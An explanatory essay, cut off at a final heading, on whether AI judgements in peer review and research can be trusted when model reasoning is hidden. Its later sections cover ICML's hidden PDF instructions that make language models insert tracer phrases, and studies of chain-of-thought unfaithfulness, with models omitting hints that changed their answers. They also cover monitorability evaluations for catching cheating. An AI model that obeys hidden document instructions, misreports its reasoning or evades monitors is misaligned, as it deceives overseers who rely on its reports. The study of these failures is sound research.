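# Can AI tools in research be trusted when their reasoning cannot be inspected?

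## What does it mean for a machine judgement to leave no trace?

AI systems now review papers, sort studies for literature reviews, grade the strength of evidence and run whole analyses. A machine judgement is a verdict from such a system that enters a research decision, such as a review score, the exclusion of a study or a claim that a result holds. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue the text they receive. Some are research agents, which carry out several steps of a study by themselves, such as searching, coding, analysing and writing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition, which includes any such system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research.

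Scientists expect one another to show how they reached a conclusion, and people often complain that machine judgements leave no trace. A trace is whatever remains of the process behind a judgement: inputs, prompts, intermediate steps, tool calls (a model's requests to other software, such as a search engine), code and outputs. Taken literally, the complaint is nearly always false, since at least the verdict remains. People who make it usually mean something more specific, but they do not all mean the same thing.

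### One manuscript, one score

An editor at a journal uploads a manuscript to a language model and asks for a score out of ten, with reasons. The model returns a 4 with two objections, that the sample of 40 patients is too small and that the comparison with earlier work is thin. The editor rejects the paper, and its author asks how the journal arrived at the score. At that point several things still exist, held by different parties.

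| Item | Who holds it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript file | Author and editor | The text that the software extracted from the file, possibly without figures or tables |
| Prompt (the instructions to the model) | Editor, for the words the editor typed | Standing instructions from the vendor of the reviewing tool |
| Model version and settings | Provider; the editor sees a name | The exact version behind the name, and any setting left at its default |
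| Hidden reasoning | Provider | Nearly all of it, for everyone else |
| Score and two paragraphs | Editor, if the editor saved them | Other answers that the editor received and threw away |

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reasoning models as generating an explicit chain of thought before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, this text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer never sees about 86% of the output they pay for. The amount of reasoning also depends on an "effort" setting, whose default differs from model to model. A note in the journal's files that gives only the model's name therefore doesn't show how much reasoning came before the 4.

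### How the 4 comes about

A language model takes all the text so far (the instructions, the manuscript and anything it has already generated) and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour of research agents built on such models to statistical regularities that the models learned in training. The manuscript affects the score through a vast number of arithmetical operations, not through a rule that subtracts two points for a small sample. The individual numbers in those operations rarely correspond to anything a reviewer would recognise as a consideration.

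If the model gives the score first, the two paragraphs do not yet exist when the "4" appears. To write them, the model generates words that are likely to follow a manuscript, a request for reasons and a low score. This new computation has some connection with the earlier one, because the network reuses internal values it computed for the preceding text, and the stated reasons may well match whatever produced the score. But no part of the procedure retrieves the causes of the 4 and translates them into English. If somebody changed the 4 to a 7 before the paragraphs began, the model would continue from the 7, probably with a fluent account of the paper's merits.

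Asking the model to explain its score afterwards is worse. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the system carries inputs and outputs forward but discards the reasoning tokens. If the editor types "why only a 4?" into such a conversation, the model answers without the reasoning text that preceded the score.

Putting the reasons before the score helps somewhat. The model then computes the score from a text that includes the reasons, so they can at least influence it. A chain of thought always comes before the answer, but experiments are needed to test whether it has the influence it appears to have. These experiments measure faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the answer.

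### DENDRAL's notebook

Older programs were easier to inspect. In 1965, a group at Stanford University wrote the first prototype of DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrum charts the fragments a molecule breaks into, with a peak at each fragment's mass. *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, a retrospective on the project, describes DENDRAL's chemical knowledge as discrete pattern–action rules (if the data look like this, do that) that a rule interpreter processed.

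Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, in *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, printed the program's rules along with a worked case, the compound 3-octanone, whose atoms can form 698 chemically stable structures without rings. The program checked the spectrum against a list of conditions for each chemical group. An ethyl ketone requires, among other conditions, high peaks at masses 57 and 72. The intensities there are 80 and 44, on a scale where the tallest peak is 100, so the program put the ethyl ketone on GOODLIST, its list of required pieces. A methyl ketone requires a high peak at mass 58, but the intensity there is 2, so the program put it on BADLIST, the list of forbidden pieces. Three candidate structures remained, with the correct one ranked first. The user could also use a dialogue option to look at the partial structure at each level of the search and tell the program to abandon a branch.

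A chemist who disagrees about the methyl ketone knows what to challenge, either the reading at mass 58 or the rule that requires a high peak there. The author of the rejected manuscript can also dispute the remark about the 40 patients, but she has no way of knowing whether winning that argument would change the score of 4.

Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, described the record they expected from their program in terms of a laboratory notebook. It would include initial conditions, intermediate conclusions and final results, a complete record of the program's exchange with the chemist (typing mistakes included), and a trace of its reasoning steps. The editor can keep a counterpart to the initial conditions and the exchange, but has only more generated text for the reasoning steps. *Methods for Generating Explanations* describes a later rule-based consultation program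 that built its explanations partly from a record of every deduction made during the consultation. With this older design, an explanation may report a bad deduction, but it is one the program actually made.

The contrast can be overstated. Ríos-García and colleagues write that DENDRAL showed its reasoning at every step. But Lindsay and colleagues, three of whom had led the project, say they did not provide interactive explanations. They also concede that the program's knowledge of valence (the number of bonds an atom can form) was scattered through so many subprograms that separating it out would be nearly impossible. Even when users could see which rule had excluded a structure, they might have no good grounds for believing the rule. Buchanan and colleagues admit that many decisions in the part of the program that predicted spectra were made for simplicity or elegance, in "deference to the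 intuitions of professionals, or out of ignorance".

Language models are only partly opaque. A process is opaque when its users cannot inspect or follow the relevant steps, and this can be true of one part of a process but not another. Ríos-García and colleagues call the process by which research agents reach conclusions "largely inaccessible to scrutiny". Yet they also ran such agents more than 25,000 times and used a language model to sort the steps in the resulting traces into operations such as forming a hypothesis or testing a prediction. They could see what an agent had requested from its tools and what the tools returned. A user who downloads a model's weights can also inspect the computation between one token and the next, but may still be unable to follow it.

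### Lost, withheld or misleading

In the example of the author's letter, if the editor had copied the 4 into a spreadsheet and closed the browser window, nobody could reconstruct what happened. Running the manuscript through the model again would produce a second judgement, which might differ from the first and, even if it matched, would not be evidence of how the first came about. The only remedy is to keep records from the start.

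Missing traces seem common among research agents, at least as far as outsiders can tell. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces that others would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small, though the survey's two coders agreed better on what developers had released than on questions such as how autonomous a system was. Developers may also have kept some traces without releasing them. Ding and colleagues contrast these systems with the "Robot Scientist" machines of the 2000s, which ran experiments in yeast genetics and logged their hypotheses and provenance (the documented data, code, sources and steps behind a claim) in machine-readable form.

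In another version of the story, the trace exists but the provider withholds it. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning. The editor can request a summary, and an editor who has turned off storage on the company's servers can also request an encrypted copy to pass back to the model in later requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does something similar. The user sees a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and a setting can leave out the summary too. The full reasoning comes back only as an encrypted "signature". The blogger McCanna opened the session logs that Anthropic's programming tool had saved on his machine, expecting to read the model's reasoning, and found a 600-character signature and no text. By his reading of the documentation, the full text requires an enterprise agreement.

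The companies have mixed motives for hiding their models' reasoning. When OpenAI first did so, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, as Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* mentions only safety. None of these reasons has much to do with whether a journal treated an author fairly.

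If a provider withholds the trace, an editor can't recover it by keeping better records. The journal needs access to the trace, through a contract, a legal duty on providers, or a model that it runs on its own machines. It can also lose that access later. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), draft documentation from Amazon's cloud service, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. A journal whose checks relied on the full text would have lost it when it upgraded. A summary is also generated text, so it adds another step between the reader and whatever produced the 4.

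Suppose that the editor kept everything and the provider handed over the chain of thought, and that all of it discusses the 40 patients. The score may still have depended on something else, such as clumsy English or an unfamiliar university on the title page. The trace would then be complete and open to anyone, but misleading, and further disclosure would only add more text of the same kind. A counterfactual test can help. This means running the same system on altered input to see whether its judgement responds as it should. The editor could change 40 patients to 400 throughout the manuscript and run the model again, several times because of the randomness. If the scores still cluster around 4, the objection to the sample carried little weight, even if the paragraph emphasises it. Changing the name of the university should not affect the scores. A judgement that passes such tests has evidence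 grounding, which means that it changes only when the evidence for it does.

### What the author is asking for

The author's question about how the journal arrived at the score can mean more than one thing. She may want to know which text the model received (did it include the appendix with the power calculation?), what instructions it was given, and whether the editor ran it once or ran it five times and picked an answer. Records can settle these questions without any insight into the model. If the records are good enough, the process has auditability, which means that an outsider can use them to establish whether a claim is supported. The claim might be that the model received the whole manuscript, or it might be a statement in the model's output, such as that the sample is 40 patients.

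She may instead want to know why the score was a 4 and not a 6. She could not learn this even from a perfect log. The model's stated reasons may be unfaithful, but counterfactual tests can give her part of the answer without relying on the model's own account. Whether the paper deserves a 4 is a separate question, though people easily confuse the two. Another reader can judge that from the manuscript alone.

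Or she may want somebody to answer for the decision. Accountability requires an identifiable party who must give reasons, answer challenges and bear consequences. A language model can reply to complaints, but unlike the editor, it has no position to lose and no power to reopen the file. If the editor reads the manuscript, agrees that it is weak and signs the letter, the author has someone to argue with, even though the model's hidden reasoning stays on the provider's servers. If the journal instead sends her the complete log and explains that the system makes these decisions, she can check a great deal about the decision but has nobody to appeal to.

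## Where do AI judgements enter scientific evaluation, and what is kept of them?

Thousands of authors have now received peer reviews written by AI. The best-documented cases come from computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences. At these conferences, volunteer reviewers write reports on each paper, area chairs weigh the reports and recommend a decision, and programme chairs run the process. An AI judgement can enter at any of these levels, labelled or not. AI tools also screen studies for literature reviews, which leaves different records.

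### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI-26, received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before. Its organisers recruited over 28,000 people to assess them and also gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first use of AI-generated reviews on live submissions across a major conference. The system used GPT-5, with credits donated by OpenAI, and produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours for under a dollar per paper.

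The software first converted each PDF into structured text, because the model had misread equations and tables in early tests with the PDF alone. GPT-5 then received both versions and worked through five stages:

- **Story:** the problem, the claimed gap in earlier research, and whether the evidence supports the main claim.
- **Presentation:** clarity, organisation and readability.
- **Evaluations:** datasets, comparisons and statistics, with the option of running Python code.
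- **Correctness:** equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with code.
- **Significance:** a web search for related work, with instructions to disregard anything that had not passed peer review.

Each stage also received the prompts and results of the earlier ones. The model then drafted a review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the five stages first and inspected the output before running the rest. A second model then searched the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, clues to an author's identity and missing sections, and the organisers read every review it flagged. This model did not receive the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was correct. The organisers separately checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews and found one error, a real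 paper attributed to the wrong venue.

The organisers saved logs and reports from every stage for auditing. They published a synopsis of each prompt but withheld the wording so that authors could not tailor papers to it. Under a special agreement to protect confidentiality, OpenAI logged neither inputs nor outputs. The company also doesn't show customers its models' raw reasoning, so the reasoning behind these 22,977 reviews probably no longer exists anywhere in readable form. The agreement addressed authors' worries about their unpublished work leaking, but it also made it harder for them to find out later where an objection came from.

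Humans still made the decisions. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. In the first phase, it appeared alongside at least two human reviews, and senior committee members could use it when choosing which papers advanced. Those papers received more human reviews, and their authors could respond to all the reviews, including the AI one, before the final decision. AAAI's instructions to reviewers also mention an AI summary of the reviewers' discussion, so the people deciding could have seen a second AI-generated text.

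### What the participants thought of the reviews

Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on nine criteria, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. AI reviews scored higher on six of the criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49).

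Respondents rated AI reviews worse on the other three criteria. They thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and include wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, they complained most often about poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

I would not lean on the exact size of these differences.

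People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews were written by AI. The mix of respondents also differed, since committee members filled in 71% of the forms about AI reviews, while authors filled in 65% of the forms about human ones. If authors are harsher than committee members about any review of their own paper, the human reviews would look worse for that reason alone. When Biswas and colleagues separated the groups, the preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members.

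About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. An AI review that gives no score could therefore still affect some outcomes, and readers of the logs of the model's stages cannot tell which ones.

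Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference in which a model had inserted 783 errors. Another model judged that the full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Errors concerning a paper's significance were the hardest to catch. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of these, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so some correct criticisms were kept only in the organisers' logs.

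### Undisclosed use at ICLR 2026

At most venues, any AI involvement comes from individual reviewers, who may not mention it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI during peer review. It also cites an earlier text analysis that found signs of language models in 6.5% to 16.9% of review text at major venues. Neither figure shows how many reviewers let a model assess the paper for them.

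The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, so outsiders can check them for signs of AI use. In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, ran its classifier on the reviews for the 2026 conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

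Emi ran the same classifier on ICLR reviews from 2022 to measure false alarms. It labelled none of the human reviews as fully generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited. These are the company's own figures, but they don't have to be exact for the estimate to hold. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 human reviews, that would account for about 76 of the 76,139 reviews at ICLR 2026.

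A more serious doubt is that the classifier may label reviews as fully generated when reviewers formed their own opinion and had a model rewrite their notes. Emi's control, the 2022 reviews, cannot be used to estimate how often this happens because it contains few if any such cases. Emi argues that reviewers did hand over their judgement, since scores rose with the amount of AI text and polishing alone should leave scores unchanged. That is suggestive, but reviewers who rely heavily on AI may also be more lenient or less careful to begin with.

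ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for the result. Its organisers announced in November that they would use detectors only to decide where area chairs should look. According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, they ran two detectors on every review and emailed the area chair when both classed a review as entirely generated. They considered detector accuracy "far from perfect" and did not want to punish reviewers who had sound opinions and some help with the writing, so area chairs treated the flag as one possible sign of a poor review. Reviewers repeatedly flagged for low quality lose their place in future years. The retrospective gives no count of flagged reviews, so Pangram's estimate is the main public figure.

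The organisers also used automated software to find invented references in the papers themselves. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people examined each paper with flagged references, and the organisers rejected a paper only after confirming the problem. Authors could appeal by producing the missing publication, but they had no comparable way to show that a reviewer's opinion came from a model.

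### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set two policies on language models for its 2026 reviewers. Policy A prohibits them, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B allows reviewers to use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish the final text, but not to ask for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a complete review. Authors could insist on Policy A or allow Policy B, and the organisers assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed.

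To detect breaches, the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for language models to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases usually appeared in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, since the reviewer might only have noticed the hidden instruction and reported it.

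The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to use no language model. They deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers, people who review in return for having their own submission considered. The organisers also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

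This evidence is much easier to inspect than a classifier's score, since anyone with the list can look for the two phrases in the review. But the phrases don't show how much of the assessment came from the model, and Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgement about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. The count is also a minimum, because most models followed the hidden instruction in over 80% of tests but not all, reviewers could escape detection by rewriting the output, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews, but the share among Policy A reviews must be higher, because the organisers did not act on reviews under Policy B.

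Under Policy B, the method could not separate permitted use from forbidden use, because the phrases might appear in a report whether the reviewer asked a model to polish it or to write all of it. ICML instructs area chairs not to disregard a review on such evidence alone and to take the review at face value. The reviewer's conversation with the model would show which use occurred, but the policy does not require reviewers to keep it. The policy does require them to use tools that limit how long the provider keeps data, which makes a surviving copy less likely.

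### Bans, disclosure and records

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the reviewer policies of 111 leading venues. Conferences on AI and language technology were more permissive than medical journals.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences (63) | Medical journals (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |
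| No policy | 17 | 1 |

Conferences that allow reviewers some use of AI mostly mean help with language. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some use, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. According to a study of publishers that Fichtl and colleagues cite, the usual reasons for a ban are confidentiality and the reviewer's accountability. Neither reason naturally leads publishers to require records of AI use. A publisher worried about leaks wants fewer copies of the manuscript, including in chat logs.

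A venue can also combine rules that the table lists separately. AAAI runs its own AI reviewing, but it forbids human reviewers from prompting language models with any part of a paper, because the systems might disclose it to other users. Reviewers may use tools to improve their wording but not to generate content. AAAI's own system worked under a contract that individual reviewers would not normally have.

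Disclosure rules are rarer than bans. Fichtl and colleagues list individual results for 26 top-ranked conferences and the 48 journals, and only four of these 74 venues are labelled as requiring disclosure: ICLR, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *Neuro-Oncology*. *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum information conference QIP, sets a more detailed rule. Reviewers must state the nature and extent of their AI use in a field on the review form, and must independently verify any AI analysis they rely on. An area chair who reads "used AI to check the proof in section 3" at least knows what to ask about. But the policy relies on reviewers to report their own use, and someone who pasted in a whole AI-written review has a strong reason to leave the field blank.

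Fichtl and colleagues' classification has no label for a requirement to keep prompts or outputs. Some venues may have a requirement that the survey did not record, but ICML's policy has none, though it is unusually detailed about which questions a reviewer may ask a model. *AI's latest casualty*, a LessWrong post about the ICML rejections, argues that peer review breaks when judgement is no longer traceable. A ban on AI use only partly meets that standard. If the reviewer obeys it, the author has a human reviewer who can answer for the report, but no record of how that person reached a view.

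Conferences can keep a record of AI use more easily when they supply the tool themselves. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is running an experiment in 2026 with a language-model interface inside the platform where reviewers submit their reports. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign participating reviewers to work without AI, to use the interface with minimal guidance or to use it with more structured guidance. Such an interface could save the whole exchange alongside the review, which a conference cannot do for a conversation in a reviewer's private account. The organisers would still have to decide whether to show the exchange to authors.

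Research funders have similar concerns about grant proposals, which contain ideas that applicants have not yet carried out. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health, citing confidentiality, prohibited its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Funders revise such rules, so this one may not describe practice in late 2026.

### What a rejected author could find out

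At AAAI-26, authors could read the AI review of their paper and knew that a machine had written it. Those whose papers were rejected in the first phase could not respond before the decision. Those whose papers advanced could write a rebuttal for human reviewers to consider, but AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* says that the AI review would not change in response. They could also raise serious problems in a comment visible only to senior committee members. Authors would have needed the organisers' logs to find out which stage of the AI review had produced an objection, or whether the model had run any code to support it. Biswas and colleagues describe no procedure for requesting those logs.

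An author at ICLR could read every review of her paper and, because the reviews are public, compare them with those of other papers. She could also run a detector herself and send the area chairs a confidential message with evidence of false claims or invented references. The flags from the organisers' detectors went to the area chairs, not to her. If a reviewer had used a model without saying so, the prompt and any discarded answers stayed with the reviewer or the model's provider.

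At ICML, an author's choice of policy partly determined what she could learn about her reviewers' use of language models. If she insisted on Policy A, she knew that none of her reviewers was allowed to use one, but not whether they had all complied. If she allowed Policy B, some of her reviewers might have been free to use one and others not. ICML revealed each reviewer's policy only to that reviewer, so even her area chair could not have told her which. At a journal that bans language models in review but cannot check for them, she would have only the journal's assurance that reviewers comply.

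Authors get the fullest access to an AI judgement when it plays no part in the decision on their paper. Before the ICML deadline, Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers. Only each paper's authors could see the feedback, and they could ignore any criticism they thought was wrong. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports 869 survey responses. Among responding authors with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments.

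## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Even a complete chain of thought would explain why the rejected author's paper got a 4 only if it were faithful. Nobody can look up the true causes and compare them with the text, so researchers introduce a cause of their own and check whether the text mentions it.

### The hint test

The usual version uses multiple-choice questions. The experimenter asks a model a question and notes its answer, say C. She then asks the same question with a hint towards a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model now answers B, the hint was probably responsible, since nothing else in the prompt changed. A judge, normally another language model, then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

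In a hypothetical experiment with 200 questions, the hint moves the model to the suggested option on 80, and the judge finds the hint mentioned in 20 of those 80 chains of thought. The faithfulness rate is 20/80, or 25%. The rate excludes the other 120 questions because the model has no need to mention a hint that didn't change its answer. If the experimenter included them, and 40 of their chains of thought also mentioned the hint, the result would be 60/200, or 30%. That would measure how often the model mentions hints, whether or not they affected its answer.

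The test can show that a chain of thought is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. If the answer depended on the hint and the text doesn't mention it, the text has left out a cause. Even if the text mentions the hint, it may misdescribe the hint's role, for example by presenting the professor's opinion as a final check on an answer that actually came from the professor.

### Acknowledgement rates since 2023

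The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). A forum post that disputes the usual reading of their results, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the design. Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in some feature. The feature affected the answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt in which every worked example has A as its answer.

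In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models and reported that DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases where the hint affected its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the measurement and got 74.8%. It gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and its judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. Even at the higher rate, the model did not acknowledge the hint in about one in four of the affected answers. Because the two results for the same model differ by 36 percentage points, anyone who quotes a faithfulness rate should say how it was measured.

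*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) compared 11 models in December 2025, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Excluding one model with very few trials, rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because Mehta counted all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint. He also identified mentions by searching the models' responses for keywords. Since OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, the GPT-5.2 figure can only describe text that customers see.

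Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of the baseline trials. He concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. That conclusion goes too far because the original question, including the hint, was still in the conversation, so the models could have noticed the hint only when asked about it.

Mehta also told the models in advance to look for hints and report them. Acknowledgement rose to 100%, but the models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of the trials that contained none. One of his keywords was "hint", so a response such as "I see no hints here" would apparently have counted as a report. Both percentages may be too high.

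### What an omission proves

A more basic difficulty is that a model might have chosen the suggested option without the hint. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, works through an example with four options. Suppose a model with no hint guesses at random, picking each option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the suggestion 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it gives the suggested answer in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of runs. The hint is responsible for 80/85 of those answers, or about 94%.

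The experimenter doesn't know this. She sees only the two totals, 25% and 85%, and can conclude that the hint was responsible for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the answers in the second total. She can't tell which answers those were. A lucky guess should not count as unfaithful just because its chain of thought omits the hint.

Guan and colleagues therefore score a set of repeated runs together. A monitor (a person or program that checks the model's output for a specified property) gets the maximum sensitivity score if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the suggested answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) objects that this score uses only observed outcomes, while whether the hint caused an answer depends on what would have happened without it. A monitor could reach 71% and still flag some runs in which the hint did not change the answer.

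Chance can also distort the results. OpenAI's tests sample each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Even if the hint has no effect, random variation will make it look effective about half the time, and the model will then seem to conceal an influence that never existed. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their own research in which a model appeared to become harder to monitor during training. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to compute the score. With this correction, too few problems remained to report any result for the later part of the training run.

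Other critics accept that the hint had an effect but dispute what the omission means. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text in ordinary language has to leave out most of what happens in a neural network, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They first reproduced the usual finding with three small models, whose chains of thought omitted the hint for at least 80% of the affected answers. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, which shows that in those cases the model had used the text to reach its answer even though the text omitted the hint.

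The researchers also generated many chains of thought for each question and computed the probability that at least one of a given number would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this probability rose to nearly 90% with 16 chains. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, generating more chains made little difference.

This is weaker support than it seems for someone who has only one chain of thought to read. If a model mentions the hint in one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 81%, but someone who reads only one attempt will most likely find no mention. And if a well-known university on the title page affected a review score, the paper's author needs to know that, whether leaving it out of the written reasoning counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

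Researchers do not agree on a replacement for the hint test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that alter the text from those that alter the model or examine its internals. It warns that a model trained to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not do better on another.

### When a model needs to write something down

A hint such as "the answer is B" is also very easy to use. A model can take it into account while generating a single token, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, studied harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR accepts that readers cannot take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether the text contains enough information to monitor a model in practice.

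METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems that have numerical answers, which are hard to guess. It kept problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and supplied clues of varying difficulty. In one clue, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser and mention that adding 4 to its solution gives the answer to the problem. In 21,272 runs where the model could not decipher the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three chains of thought that plausibly omitted both the clue and the steps of deciphering it.

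That near-perfect result depends on a lenient standard, which the written reasoning met if it showed the steps, even if it did not mention using a clue. When METR required an explicit mention, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically ignored them otherwise.

METR then gave another model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well with simple clues, which the chains of thought often did not mention. This is probably because a chain of thought that gives the answer to a very hard problem without deriving it looks suspicious, whether or not it mentions a clue.

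### Record or warning sign

These results bear on a dispute about what a chain of thought is for. On the sceptical side, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the assumption that chains of thought make a model interpretable. On this view, a chain of thought cannot serve as a record of the model's decision because it may omit whatever decided the answer. The paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought made this assumption, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

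OpenAI's researchers reply that a chain of thought can be useful without being a complete record. They care about monitorability, which they define as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies long numbers without writing out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not fully faithful, but any reader who knows that fact can follow it. A faithful text can also be useless, for instance if it is in French and the monitor reads only English.

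In December 2025 OpenAI presented 13 evaluations of monitorability. Some use hints or similar changes to the input. Others use mathematics and physics problems that experts believe can be solved in only a few ways, so a correct answer shows which steps the model must have taken. The rest use tasks where the outcome shows that the model misbehaved, such as an impossible programming task whose tests nevertheless pass. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

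Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In one task, Scruples, the model reads a real anecdote and judges whether its author behaved badly. The experimenters varied whether the user was the anecdote's author, or added the user's opinion, and monitors had great difficulty detecting when this had affected the verdict. OpenAI released most of the datasets in April 2026, along with code for computing the score, and other developers have begun to use them, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

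Monitors can also raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with misleading cues and found that monitors often flagged answers that the cue had not changed. They measured this oversensitivity by multiplying the rate of flags by the rate of unchanged answers, and the result reached 54.7% for one model. In other cases, a model explicitly wrote that it had used a misleading cue, and the monitor classed this as reasonable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

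Both sides have a point, because they have different uses in mind. A company that wants to catch cheating can specify what its monitor should look for, and can tolerate some gaps if it has other safeguards. Researchers also need to be able to use a scientific record to investigate questions that nobody thought of when the model produced its answer. If a critic later suspects that an agent favoured studies with confident abstracts, a monitor's report that the agent did not cheat won't help her find out whether it did.

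### Cues that arrive through tools

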